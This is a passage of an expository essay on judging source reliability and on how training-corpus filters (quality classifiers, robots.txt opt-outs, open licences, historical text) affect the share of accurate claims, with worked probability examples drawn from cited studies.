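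The obvious remedy is to score smaller units, but the data for each unit quickly becomes scarce. The dataset in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* has 25,141 articles, but only a few from some sites because so many of the links no longer worked. If someone checks four articles from a site and finds all four correct, the site's true accuracy could easily be 70%, since a site that accurate would get all four right about a quarter of the time.

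### Sources that copy one another

If a second harbour official independently confirms the ship's departure and is as reliable as the first, the likelihood ratios multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, and the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99. If the second official copied the first official's letter, the probability should stay at 0.90.

Goldman proves this by asking how likely the second person, Y, is to agree once the first, X, has spoken. Y's agreement contributes its own likelihood ratio:

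P(Y asserts c | X asserts c, c true) / P(Y asserts c | X asserts c, c false)

A blind follower agrees with X whether or not c is true, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who repeats only 40% of what X says, as long as the truth of c doesn't affect whether the follower repeats it. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y has some chance of noticing when X is wrong, perhaps from having watched the ship or checked X's reasons.

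In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copier could add evidence, for example, by choosing carefully whom to copy. If a cautious editor reprints only reports from correspondents who have proved accurate, a reader who doesn't know a correspondent can treat the reprint as evidence of that correspondent's accuracy. Goldman's formula can account for this, because such an editor is more likely to reprint a report if it is true. But a website that automatically republishes everything it finds adds no evidence, so a curator who counts its pages as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

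Copying is common on the web, often without credit, and it can make a majority vote go wrong. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five databases list the employers of five researchers. One database is entirely correct, but two others copied from a fourth that has three errors, so the majority is wrong about three of the researchers. Ignoring the two copies gives the right answer for four researchers, and giving more weight to the most accurate database gives it for the fifth.

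Copied mistakes also make copying detectable. Suppose two databases are each wrong about 20% of the time, and every question has ten possible wrong answers. In the model that Dong and colleagues use, independent databases would give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. If one copied 80% of its entries from the other, that would rise to 16%. A shared mistake is therefore about 40 times as likely if there was copying, while a shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely. But this test requires knowing which answers are mistakes, so the method alternates between estimating who copied whom and estimating what is true.

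### Knowledge-Based Trust

Six years later Dong was at Google, working on a much larger version of the problem. Google's PageRank measures a page's importance by the links it receives from other pages, which mostly reflect popularity. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues proposed in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) to score a site by how often its factual statements were correct.

Sixteen programs called extractors read web pages and turned statements into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Nobody could check billions of these by hand, so the method, KBT for short, estimated the truth of the statements and the accuracy of the sites together:

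1. Assume at first that every site is right 80% of the time.
2. For each fact, compare the values that different sites give, and calculate the probability of each value, giving accurate sites more weight.
3. Re-estimate each site's accuracy as the average probability of the statements it makes.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The weights come from the same likelihood ratio as before. A site with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and each of n possible wrong values with probability (1 − A)/n. The ratio of these two probabilities is nA/(1 − A). In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. With an accuracy of 0.6 and ten possible wrong values, each page has a ratio of 15. The resulting probability is 0.995 for "USA" and 0.004 for "Kenya".

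Getting this much confidence from pages that are right only 60% of the time depends on the assumption that wrong pages scatter across ten different answers. That assumption fails when errors are coherent. If every mistaken page gave "Kenya" as the answer, each page's ratio would be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the same four-to-two split would make "USA" only 69% probable.

The extractors were also a problem because they misread pages much more often than the pages themselves were wrong. In the same example, five extractors produce twelve readings of "USA" and twelve of "Kenya", although only two pages actually say "Kenya". KBT's main innovation was a second layer in the model that estimates how reliable each extractor is and uses this to judge whether a page really makes a statement. Without it, an accurate site could score badly because an extractor had misread it.

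Dong and colleagues also had to choose what to count as a source. They wanted to score each page separately, or even each kind of fact on each page, since a page might be right about birthplaces and wrong about dates. But 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five triples, so when there was too little data, the method pooled similar facts from across the site, or all of the site's facts if necessary.

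"Knowledge-Based Trust" reports scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, based on 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages. The results were tested against Freebase, a database of facts that could settle only 26% of the triples. When Freebase was also used to set the sites' initial accuracies, the basic model's score on a standard measure of how well it ranked true triples above false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69, though some of this gain may come from using the same database for the test. Agreement between websites was apparently a weak guide to the truth without some facts from outside.

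#### Comparison with PageRank

Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, KBT and PageRank were almost unrelated. Dong and colleagues then examined 100 sites with KBT scores above 0.9. They counted a site as trustworthy if at least nine of ten sampled triples were correct, the extractors had read them properly, and the facts were relevant to the site's topic and not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed, but only 20 of them had a PageRank above 0.5.

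The opposite happened with 15 gossip sites. Fourteen were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by KBT. Forums often scored badly too. One answer on Yahoo's question site said that Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand, but she was born in Wales.

These results are good evidence that popularity is a poor substitute for accuracy, but weaker evidence that KBT measures accuracy well. The manual check covered only high-scoring sites, and a site could get a high score for trivial facts. On a site about Hindi films, for example, most of the triples might just be statements that a film is in Hindi. KBT could also assess only simple facts that fit into triples, which excludes most of what people argue about. It also could not detect sites that copied from one another, because the techniques for doing so could not yet handle billions of sources.

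#### What followed

The 2015 paper describes KBT as a signal that could complement PageRank, and reports an experiment rather than a change to Google's search results. Some later researchers have gone back to predicting a site's reputation. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled monthly snapshots of the web, each with more than 40 million sites and a billion links. They trained models to predict experts' ratings of news sites from the sites' links, their text and how both changed over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model was off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods.

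Such a model can extend expert ratings to sites that no expert has looked at, but it doesn't check any of their claims. Kondrup and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort sites into credible and not credible, with 85% accuracy. About 650,000 of the labelled sites for this task came from phishing datasets, and fewer than 5,000 came from misinformation datasets. The classifier's accuracy therefore probably measures how well it detects phishing sites more than how well it detects false news.

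*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the idea behind KBT. The system answers the same factual questions from each source's documents and takes a vote on the answers. It then gives more weight to sources that agreed with the winning answers and repeats the process. Because a language model reads the documents, the claims don't have to fit into triples.

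In a test on real sources, the system used Google News to check claims by two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, close to the actual figure of 0.165. Both numbers cover only claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact chose to examine, so they probably understate the politician's overall reliability. For the X account, the estimate was 0.66 and the actual figure 0.74, even though the system misjudged about one post in five. Some of its mistakes cancelled out in the average, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a particular post is true.

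Hwang and colleagues say that their method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. It also needs periodic updates, and a reliable source can suddenly become unreliable between them. If someone hacks the source's account, for example, the hacker's posts would benefit from the account's good record until the next update.

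## What quality filters select for

Knowledge-Based Trust worked much better when it started from a database of known facts. People who build training corpora have usually relied on signs that are easier to collect, such as how many people voted for a page, how closely its wording resembles Wikipedia's, or how educational a language model rates it. Filters that use these signs improve models' scores on many tests, but they rarely include a step in which a person or program checks a claim.

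### Reddit votes and reference texts

In 2019, OpenAI needed a large collection of text to train GPT-2. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was big enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible, and sorting them by hand would have been too expensive. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, relied on Reddit users' votes instead. They collected pages whose links on Reddit had at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. After removing duplicates and Wikipedia articles, they had about 8 million documents, which they called WebText.

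Karma measures popularity. Radford and colleagues described it only as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation for a public imitation of WebText, calls the process "decentralized curation by design", which makes it sound more like an editor's judgment. An article with an invented quotation could easily get the three votes needed for inclusion, and an accurate article was left out if no Reddit user had linked to it.

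The votes also affected which publishers ended up in the corpus. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined another imitation, OpenWebText, and found that 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 1.5% each.

GPT-3 needed far more text, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and filtered it with a classifier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled a set of "high-quality reference corpora". The classifier's positive examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and collections of books, and its negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. It learned a weight for each word or short phrase based on which group the term was more typical of, and scored a new page by adding up the weights of the terms on it. Nobody labelled individual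 pages as good or bad, or as true or false.

This process reduced 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the discarded share at about 98.7%. OpenAI then gave the reference texts extra weight, so GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Because WebText was among the reference texts, Reddit votes influenced which web pages the filter kept, including pages that no Reddit user had seen.

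Other developers used similar reference texts. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes how to rebuild two of their filters. The one for Google's PaLM model used Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books as positive examples, and the one for the Pile, a public corpus, used only OpenWebText. A third tool, CCNet, sorts pages into three groups by how predictable their text is to a model of Wikipedia's language. *Dolma* (2024) notes that people often interpret these groups as high, medium and low quality. The practice continues for languages with little text online. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores Somali pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia, and acknowledges that nobody has compared these scores with human judgments at scale.

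Meta chose different positive examples for its first LLaMA model. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited as references on Wikipedia from randomly chosen pages, and discarded pages not classified as references. This comes closer to a judgment of reliability, because Wikipedia asks its editors to cite reliable sources. But the editors judged only the pages they cited, and often for only one claim on the page. The classifier kept any page with similar wording, including pages that no editor would have accepted.

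### Educational pages and helpful answers

Two filters from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, moved away from Wikipedia and books as the standard. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, explain how the FineWeb-Edu filter works:

1. A large language model, Llama 3, reads a sample of web pages and scores each one from 0 to 5 for educational value.
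2. A much smaller model learns to predict those scores from the text.
3. The smaller model scores the whole corpus, since running the large one on every page would cost too much. Curators typically keep pages that score at least 3.

The labels are therefore a language model's ratings of how educational each page is, and the classifier learns to predict them. Neither model looks anything up, so a clear, well-organised explanation of an invented disease could score well, although Llama 3 might give a lower score to a page that contradicts something it learned in training.

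*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) compared several filters for choosing training data by training otherwise similar models on the data each filter selected. The best filter was a simple classifier trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, and half were positive examples from two sources: OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the positive examples.

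On DCLM's main set of tests, a model trained on data chosen by this classifier scored 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a classifier trained on GPT-3's kinds of reference text and 35.7 for one trained on Wikipedia alone. The most carefully sourced reference text therefore did not help the most. In a separate experiment with smaller models, replacing a third of the filtered web data with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar material lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. Selecting for popularity, by keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, also produced a worse model than leaving that filter out.

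The choice of positive examples can change how a filter treats a whole kind of source. GPT-3's classifier learned from a corpus full of newspaper articles. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on DCLM's kind of examples, examined its most extreme scores, and concluded that the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. The same accurate news report could therefore score high on one filter and low on the other.

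### Open corpora of 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, illustrates how far these classifiers have spread. It deliberately avoided them for its first Dolma corpus, using simple rules about features such as length and punctuation instead. For Dolma 3, the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models, it adopted DCLM's approach and added two collections of chatbot conversations to the positive examples.

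The scores also have more influence than before. DCLM's filter only accepted or rejected pages, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using scores within each of 24 topics to set how often a page appears in the training data. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, so the model trains seven times on any false page in that top group.

A more recent example is Beam, an open model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection first tried the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small, deliberately difficult set of pages that its staff had labelled good or bad. Given one good page and one bad page, DCLM's classifier scored the good one higher 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, barely better than chance. Reflection therefore had a strong language model label several hundred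 thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and trained its own classifier on the labels. On the same test, that classifier scored the good page higher 91% of the time.

Reflection's main test measured how much computing power a model needed to predict unseen text at a given level of skill. By that measure, its classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's on general web text. But the test scores a model's prediction of the next word the same way whether the sentence is true or false. None of the filtering steps Reflection describes for web pages checks claims against outside evidence. Reflection does call the data for a later training stage, which includes programming problems, "verifiable". Running code can show whether it works, but most web prose has no equivalent test.

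Other recent corpora score several qualities separately. *CuraWeb* (2026) rates writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes pages that score badly on even one of them, which cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) scores its Portuguese corpus for educational quality and toxicity. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with one trained partly on pages a language model had rated as educational.

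*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) is unusual because it lists "factual accuracy" among its scores. Its developers fine-tuned language models to score every document on accuracy, grammar, coherence and other qualities. If the scoring model sees only the document's text, it can catch errors that conflict with what it has learned, such as a wrong capital city. It will have more trouble with recent events, obscure subjects and mistakes that were common in its training data.

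| Filter | Positive examples | What earns a high score | Closest thing to a check on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | None (a rule, with no classifier) | At least 3 karma on Reddit | Reddit users' votes |
| GPT-3 | WebText, Wikipedia and books | Words and phrases typical of those texts | Whatever editing the reference texts had received |
| LLaMA | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Wording like that of cited pages | Wikipedia editors' choice of references |
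| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that Llama 3 rated as educational | Features that predict Llama 3's rating | Llama 3's impression of the page |
| DCLM and Dolma 3 | Chatbot answers and popular Reddit explanations | Wording like that of a helpful answer | Votes on the Reddit posts |
| Beam | Pages that a language model chose to keep | Features that predict that choice | The language model's impression of the page |

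### Testing GPT-3's filter against news outlets

Gururangan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a quality filter favours accurate sources. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as positive examples and the same amount of Common Crawl as negative ones. Their version distinguished the two groups with 91.7% accuracy on unseen text.

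The researchers first tested whose writing the filter would keep. They collected 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, because they could match each school's location to census data. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was small. For example, when local home values doubled, a school's average score was only about one percentage point higher. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

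Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using words like "I" and "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9. None of these features has much to do with whether an article is right.

To test for factuality, Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. If the filter tracked accuracy, the first group should have scored higher, but there was no statistically significant difference (p = 0.085).

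The samples were large, so the test is unlikely to have missed a sizable difference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used here measures the biggest gap between two groups in the share of items below any given score. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about 2 percentage points. Wherever a curator set the threshold, the filter would therefore have kept almost the same share of articles from unreliable outlets as from reliable ones.

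The comparison is limited because the ratings apply to whole outlets rather than single articles, which would make any real effect harder to see. It also covers only news, so it can't show whether the filter removes less accurate pages of other kinds, such as scams.

The filter's scores also differed from other human judgments of quality. Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, they correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12). The essay question mattered far more, with essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scoring much higher than essays about group travel. Among books, Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction.

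### Tests of newer filters

Nobody seems to have repeated the factuality test on FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or the filters that followed them. The closest experiment is one on style by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia articles, changing the presentation but not the information, and scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones.

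The rewritten pages scored higher on average with all three classifiers, and FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% or 7% of pages went from failing FineWeb-Edu's usual threshold to passing it. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose in each of the 26 subject areas tested.

Some of this increase may be deserved. A page that explains something more clearly is arguably more educational, and the rewriting model probably changed some of the content despite its instructions. But clearer presentation doesn't make a false claim true, so the experiment is good evidence that the score can rise without any gain in accuracy.

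Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the original labels. They asked students to score 100 pages using the same criteria as the language model, and the students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The pages were among those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on typical pages.

### From resemblance to reliability

Curators who treat a high quality score as a sign of accuracy are relying on an argument that they rarely spell out:

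1. The reference texts are reliable.
2. The more a text resembles them, the more reliable it tends to be.
3. Therefore, a text with a high score is reliable.

The first premise is partly true. Wikipedia is fairly reliable, and many books and newspapers have editors. But the books in these collections include many romance and mystery novels, which mostly aren't meant to be true, and Reddit users could vote for a link because it was funny. The premise has become less plausible as developers have replaced encyclopedias with answers from chatbots, which sometimes make things up. Simple explanations that are popular on Reddit may also be wrong, because many voters presumably don't know the subject well enough to spot a mistake.

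The second premise is weaker, because a classifier of this kind scores only the words, and a true sentence can have almost the same words as a false one. "Catherine Zeta-Jones was born in Wales" and "Catherine Zeta-Jones was born in New Zealand" would get very similar scores. Cleaning can even delete the few words that would help. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) points out that C4, a widely used web corpus, removes the tag "[citation needed]", which Wikipedia editors use to mark unsourced claims.

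A high score from GPT-3's filter may be only weak evidence that an article comes from a reliable outlet. If a curator sets the threshold so that half of the articles from reliable outlets pass, a gap of 2 percentage points means that between 48% and 52% of articles from unreliable outlets pass too. The likelihood ratio is therefore between about 0.96 and 1.04. By Bayes' rule, if an article was equally likely to come from either kind of outlet, passing the filter would raise the probability that it came from a reliable one from 50% to 51% at most.

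The premise is more plausible for the worst pages. A list of random keywords or an advertisement for a fake pharmacy looks nothing like Wikipedia, and removing such pages probably makes a corpus more accurate on average. But such filtering doesn't help a curator choose between two fluent articles that disagree, and it may even give false confidence in whichever one is kept.

Resemblance to the reference texts can also be faked. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people who want to spread a message could rewrite their pages to get past a filter. Language models make this easy, so a professional style is probably weaker evidence of care than it was when GPT-3's developers chose their reference texts.

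### The case for judging filters by benchmarks

The developers of these filters wanted to train better models with less computing power, and they never promised to certify the truth. They measured success with benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and by that standard the filters work. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models' average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 51.6% without a quality classifier, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's and 55.1% with DCLM's.

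The advantage of filtering depends on the scale of training and how strict the filter is. Gururangan and colleagues cite work showing that aggressive use of GPT-3's filter can make models worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that with enough computation, training on unfiltered Common Crawl would eventually produce better results than the filters it tested. That could take up to about 10^30 operations, roughly 300,000 times what Reflection used to pretrain Beam, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token. Filtering will therefore remain worthwhile for a while.

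FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the small models' accuracy on MMLU, one of the nine benchmarks, from 30.3% to 34.3%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, law and medicine. A defender of the filters might argue that such gains are evidence of more accurate data, because a model that answers more factual questions correctly has presumably learned more true things.

A model trained on filtered data could have learned the answers to a test simply by seeing more pages about the test's subjects. To test this, Wettig and colleagues sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, such as health or entertainment, and 24 formats, such as academic writing or comment sections. They measured how much of each topic and format a filter kept, then built a new corpus with the same proportions by choosing pages at random within each category. The new corpus reproduced the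 filter's mix of topics and formats, but not its selection of individual pages.

For FineWeb-Edu, this random selection produced 73% of the improvement on MMLU and 84% of the average improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from a higher proportion of science pages, which doesn't show that the filter can pick the more accurate of two science pages. For DCLM, the random selection produced only 56% of the improvement on MMLU and 35% of the average improvement. Wettig and colleagues say the rest may reflect features that their categories miss, such as misspellings and factual errors. DCLM's filter may therefore remove some inaccurate pages, but nobody has measured this.

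### How a quality filter changes the mix of sources

The same experiment shows that a quality filter can change where a corpus comes from without using a list of approved websites. Suppose a crawl contains five comment pages for every academic page, and a filter keeps 40% of the academic pages and 2% of the comment pages. The filtered corpus will have four academic pages for every comment page. Researchers write most academic pages, so the filter has in effect selected by author.

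Wettig and colleagues found shifts of this kind with both filters. Each increased the share of politics, health, science and history, and of formats such as tutorials and academic writing. But DCLM's filter kept far more comment sections, creative writing, and pages about games and entertainment than the other did. A developer who switches between them therefore changes which people the model learns from, even if the stated aim is only to improve quality.

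This evidence about origin is indirect because the categories describe a page's subject and format, not its publisher. Academic writing can appear on a personal blog, and a university website can have a comment section. The school newspapers are more direct evidence, since Gururangan and colleagues knew where each one came from and the scores varied with location.

A curator might reasonably select by origin, since medical journals, for example, are probably more accurate about drug doses than comment sections are. A curator who does this openly can ask how reliable each source has been on that subject. But when a single score mixes origin with style and topic, the filter may remove a nurse's accurate comment about a dosing error in a polished article because the comment is informal, and keep the article.

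Curators could measure the effect by counting the pages each website contributes before and after filtering, as they could for filters based on permission. This would take little work, because many corpora made from Common Crawl still have each page's web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) attached these addresses to the text during training.

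## How permission and licence filters change which claims remain

Developers also remove pages, regardless of how they are written, if the publisher has refused AI crawlers, the licence doesn't allow reuse, or a machine generated the text. These rules don't test whether claims are true, but they can still change the share of true claims in a corpus, because permission, licence and age are all related to reliability.

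### Crawler permissions

A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt at a standard address, such as example.com/robots.txt, with instructions for crawlers. Each group of lines names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the parts of the site it should avoid. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), the formal standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and warns that these rules don't control access.

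Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared how 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites use these files. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, classing sites rated high or very high as reputable and those rated low or very low as misinformation. They left out sites with middling ratings, so the contrast is sharper than it would be across all news sites.

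Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when the figures were about 23% and 5%.

Popularity probably explains some of the gap, because reputable sites tend to be more popular and popular sites may have more staff to maintain robots.txt files. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, 13 misinformation sites had a robots.txt file, and four of those blocked an AI crawler. That rate is higher than for misinformation sites in general but only about half the rate for reputable sites, and 13 sites are too few to support a firm conclusion.

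### An example with 100 news sites

Suppose a corpus draws on 80 reliable and 20 unreliable news sites, and its developer removes every site that blocks at least one AI crawler. Using the study's percentages:

- Reliable sites left: 80 × (1 − 0.600) = 32
- Unreliable sites left: 20 × (1 − 0.091) = 18.2
- Unreliable share: 18.2 / (32 + 18.2) = 36%

The unreliable share rises from 20% to 36%, although the number of unreliable sites falls slightly. Removing these sites multiplies the odds that a remaining site is unreliable by 0.909/0.400, or 2.27, whatever the original mix. If only 1% of the sites had been unreliable, the share would rise to 2.2%.

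The result also depends on which opt-outs the developer honours, because a site can block some AI crawlers and allow others. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 34% of the 50 biggest news sites blocked all 11 AI crawlers it checked, and 14% blocked none. The table repeats the calculation for several rules, using figures from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues.

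| Sites the developer leaves out | Reliable sites left | Unreliable sites left | Unreliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Those whose robots.txt blocks any AI crawler | 32 | 18.2 | 36% |
| Those whose robots.txt blocks GPTBot | 38 | 19 | 33% |
| Those whose robots.txt blocks CCBot | 41.4 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Those that block any AI crawler, except for a quarter of the reliable ones, which sell a licence | 44 | 18.2 | 29% |
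| Those whose servers refuse requests from ClaudeBot | 60.2 | 14.9 | 20% |

The licensing row is hypothetical, but such deals exist. Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* mentions that the publisher Axel Springer lets OpenAI use news from its sites to answer users' questions, though a deal like that doesn't necessarily cover training. To bring the unreliable share back down to 20%, a developer would have to license about 85% of the reliable sites that had opted out.

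The last row covers enforcement. Some websites block visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers, whatever their robots.txt files say. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues posed as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites apparently blocked them. A crawler that ignored robots.txt could therefore have collected pages from about the same share of each group. The shift in the other rows happens only if developers obey robots.txt.

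These calculations assume that sites without a robots.txt file behave like the others. This hardly matters, because the main result is still 36% if those sites count as allowing everything. The calculations also assume that each site supplies the same number of pages, which could matter a lot, since one large newspaper can publish more pages than hundreds of small sites combined.

The share of unreliable sites also differs from the share of false claims. If 5% of claims on reliable sites and 40% of claims on unreliable ones were false, honouring every opt-out would raise the false share from 12% to about 18%.

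### Opt-outs outside the news

News sites block crawlers far more often than most websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites and found that 0.70% to 3.82% opted out of AI training, depending on the country. Large sites opt out more often. Lawenda cites an audit of three training corpora in which 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

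Default settings chosen by e-commerce platforms and hosting companies, rather than decisions by site owners, produced 78% of these opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. When a company turns the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites have it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must turn it on themselves. An opt-out by a Czech online shop may therefore show only which software the shop uses. There is no reason to expect the pattern among English-language news sites to hold for such shops.

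### Models trained without the opted-out pages

Some developers already apply opt-outs retroactively. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes removing pages from FineWeb if their sites had since blocked popular AI crawlers.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how permission filtering affects a model's performance. They removed pages from FineWeb-Edu if their sites blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. Across ten general benchmarks, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the reduced corpus averaged 42.8%, so losing the pages made no clear difference. Removing another 1,158 news publishers also made little difference, and the average was 42.6%.

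Claims can survive an opt-out because websites republish one another's articles. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page, and in the reduced corpus 0.267% still did. Fan and colleagues found that many of the remaining matches were republished articles. An opt-out can therefore remove the original and leave a copy on a site that the publisher doesn't control, so the same claims remain with worse provenance.

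The model trained on the reduced corpus did noticeably worse on factual questions altered to mislead models, and Fan and colleagues think the missing newspaper articles are a likely reason. In a separate experiment, restoring medical pages late in training improved results on medical questions. These results fit the worry that opt-outs remove useful corrections, but they don't test it directly, because nobody compared how often the models trained on the full and reduced corpora repeated claims from misinformation sites.

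### Openly licensed text

A curator can include only publishers who have given permission, rather than just removing those who refuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. The 30 sources include open-access research papers, wikis, court decisions, computer code, patents going back to 1782 and books published before 1929.

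Most of the checking concerned who had the right to grant permission. People sometimes repost a copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to give, which is called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues excluded entire collections because they couldn't trust the licence information. They also searched web pages for Creative Commons notices, then reviewed the 1,000 largest sites by hand, since a notice might cover only one photograph on a page. These checks covered provenance, not accuracy, so an openly licensed page with a wrong drug dose would pass them all.

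The effect of such a filter on accuracy is hard to predict because open licences are common among different kinds of writers. Scientists publish under them, and text by US federal employees is automatically in the public domain. But the filter removes most newspapers, and some of what remains is reliable only in a narrow sense. For example, the official record of the British Parliament is good evidence of what a member said in a debate but much weaker evidence that the member was right.

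Kandpal and colleagues also trained small models on several corpora. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile scored higher than the FineWeb model on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science, but lower on several tests of everyday common sense. They suggest this pattern reflects the subjects the corpus covers. As with the quality filters, a higher score on science questions doesn't show that the individual pages are more accurate.

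### Old books

Copyright lasts for decades, so text whose copyright has expired is old. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the texts in Common Corpus, a large public-domain dataset, come from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A medical manual from 1850 can be authentic, complete and lawful to use, and still recommend mercury as a treatment.

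Several groups have trained models only on historical text, mainly to study the past or to test how well models can anticipate later events. These models also show what a corpus can lack when its texts are selected only by age. The developer of *GPT-1905*, a model trained on English text from before 1905, notes that its training text doesn't cover special relativity or the photon.

The best comparison is in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931, a cutoff they chose because older works are in the public domain in the United States. They trained a "modern twin" with the same design and computing power on FineWeb. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect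 that poor scans and differences in subject matter explain much of the rest. In another experiment, models trained on automatic transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

Old text also passes on the prejudices of its time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period headline about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study and invented its numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. The headline was a leading prompt, and a neutral opening produced an ordinary birth notice. The invented figures are a separate problem from the prejudice, because a model can produce them even if no book in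 its training data contained them.

These examples show missing knowledge, prejudice and invention. Nobody seems to have measured how often such models assert scientific claims that researchers have since overturned. Such a measurement would provide the most direct evidence that models retain old errors from their training data.

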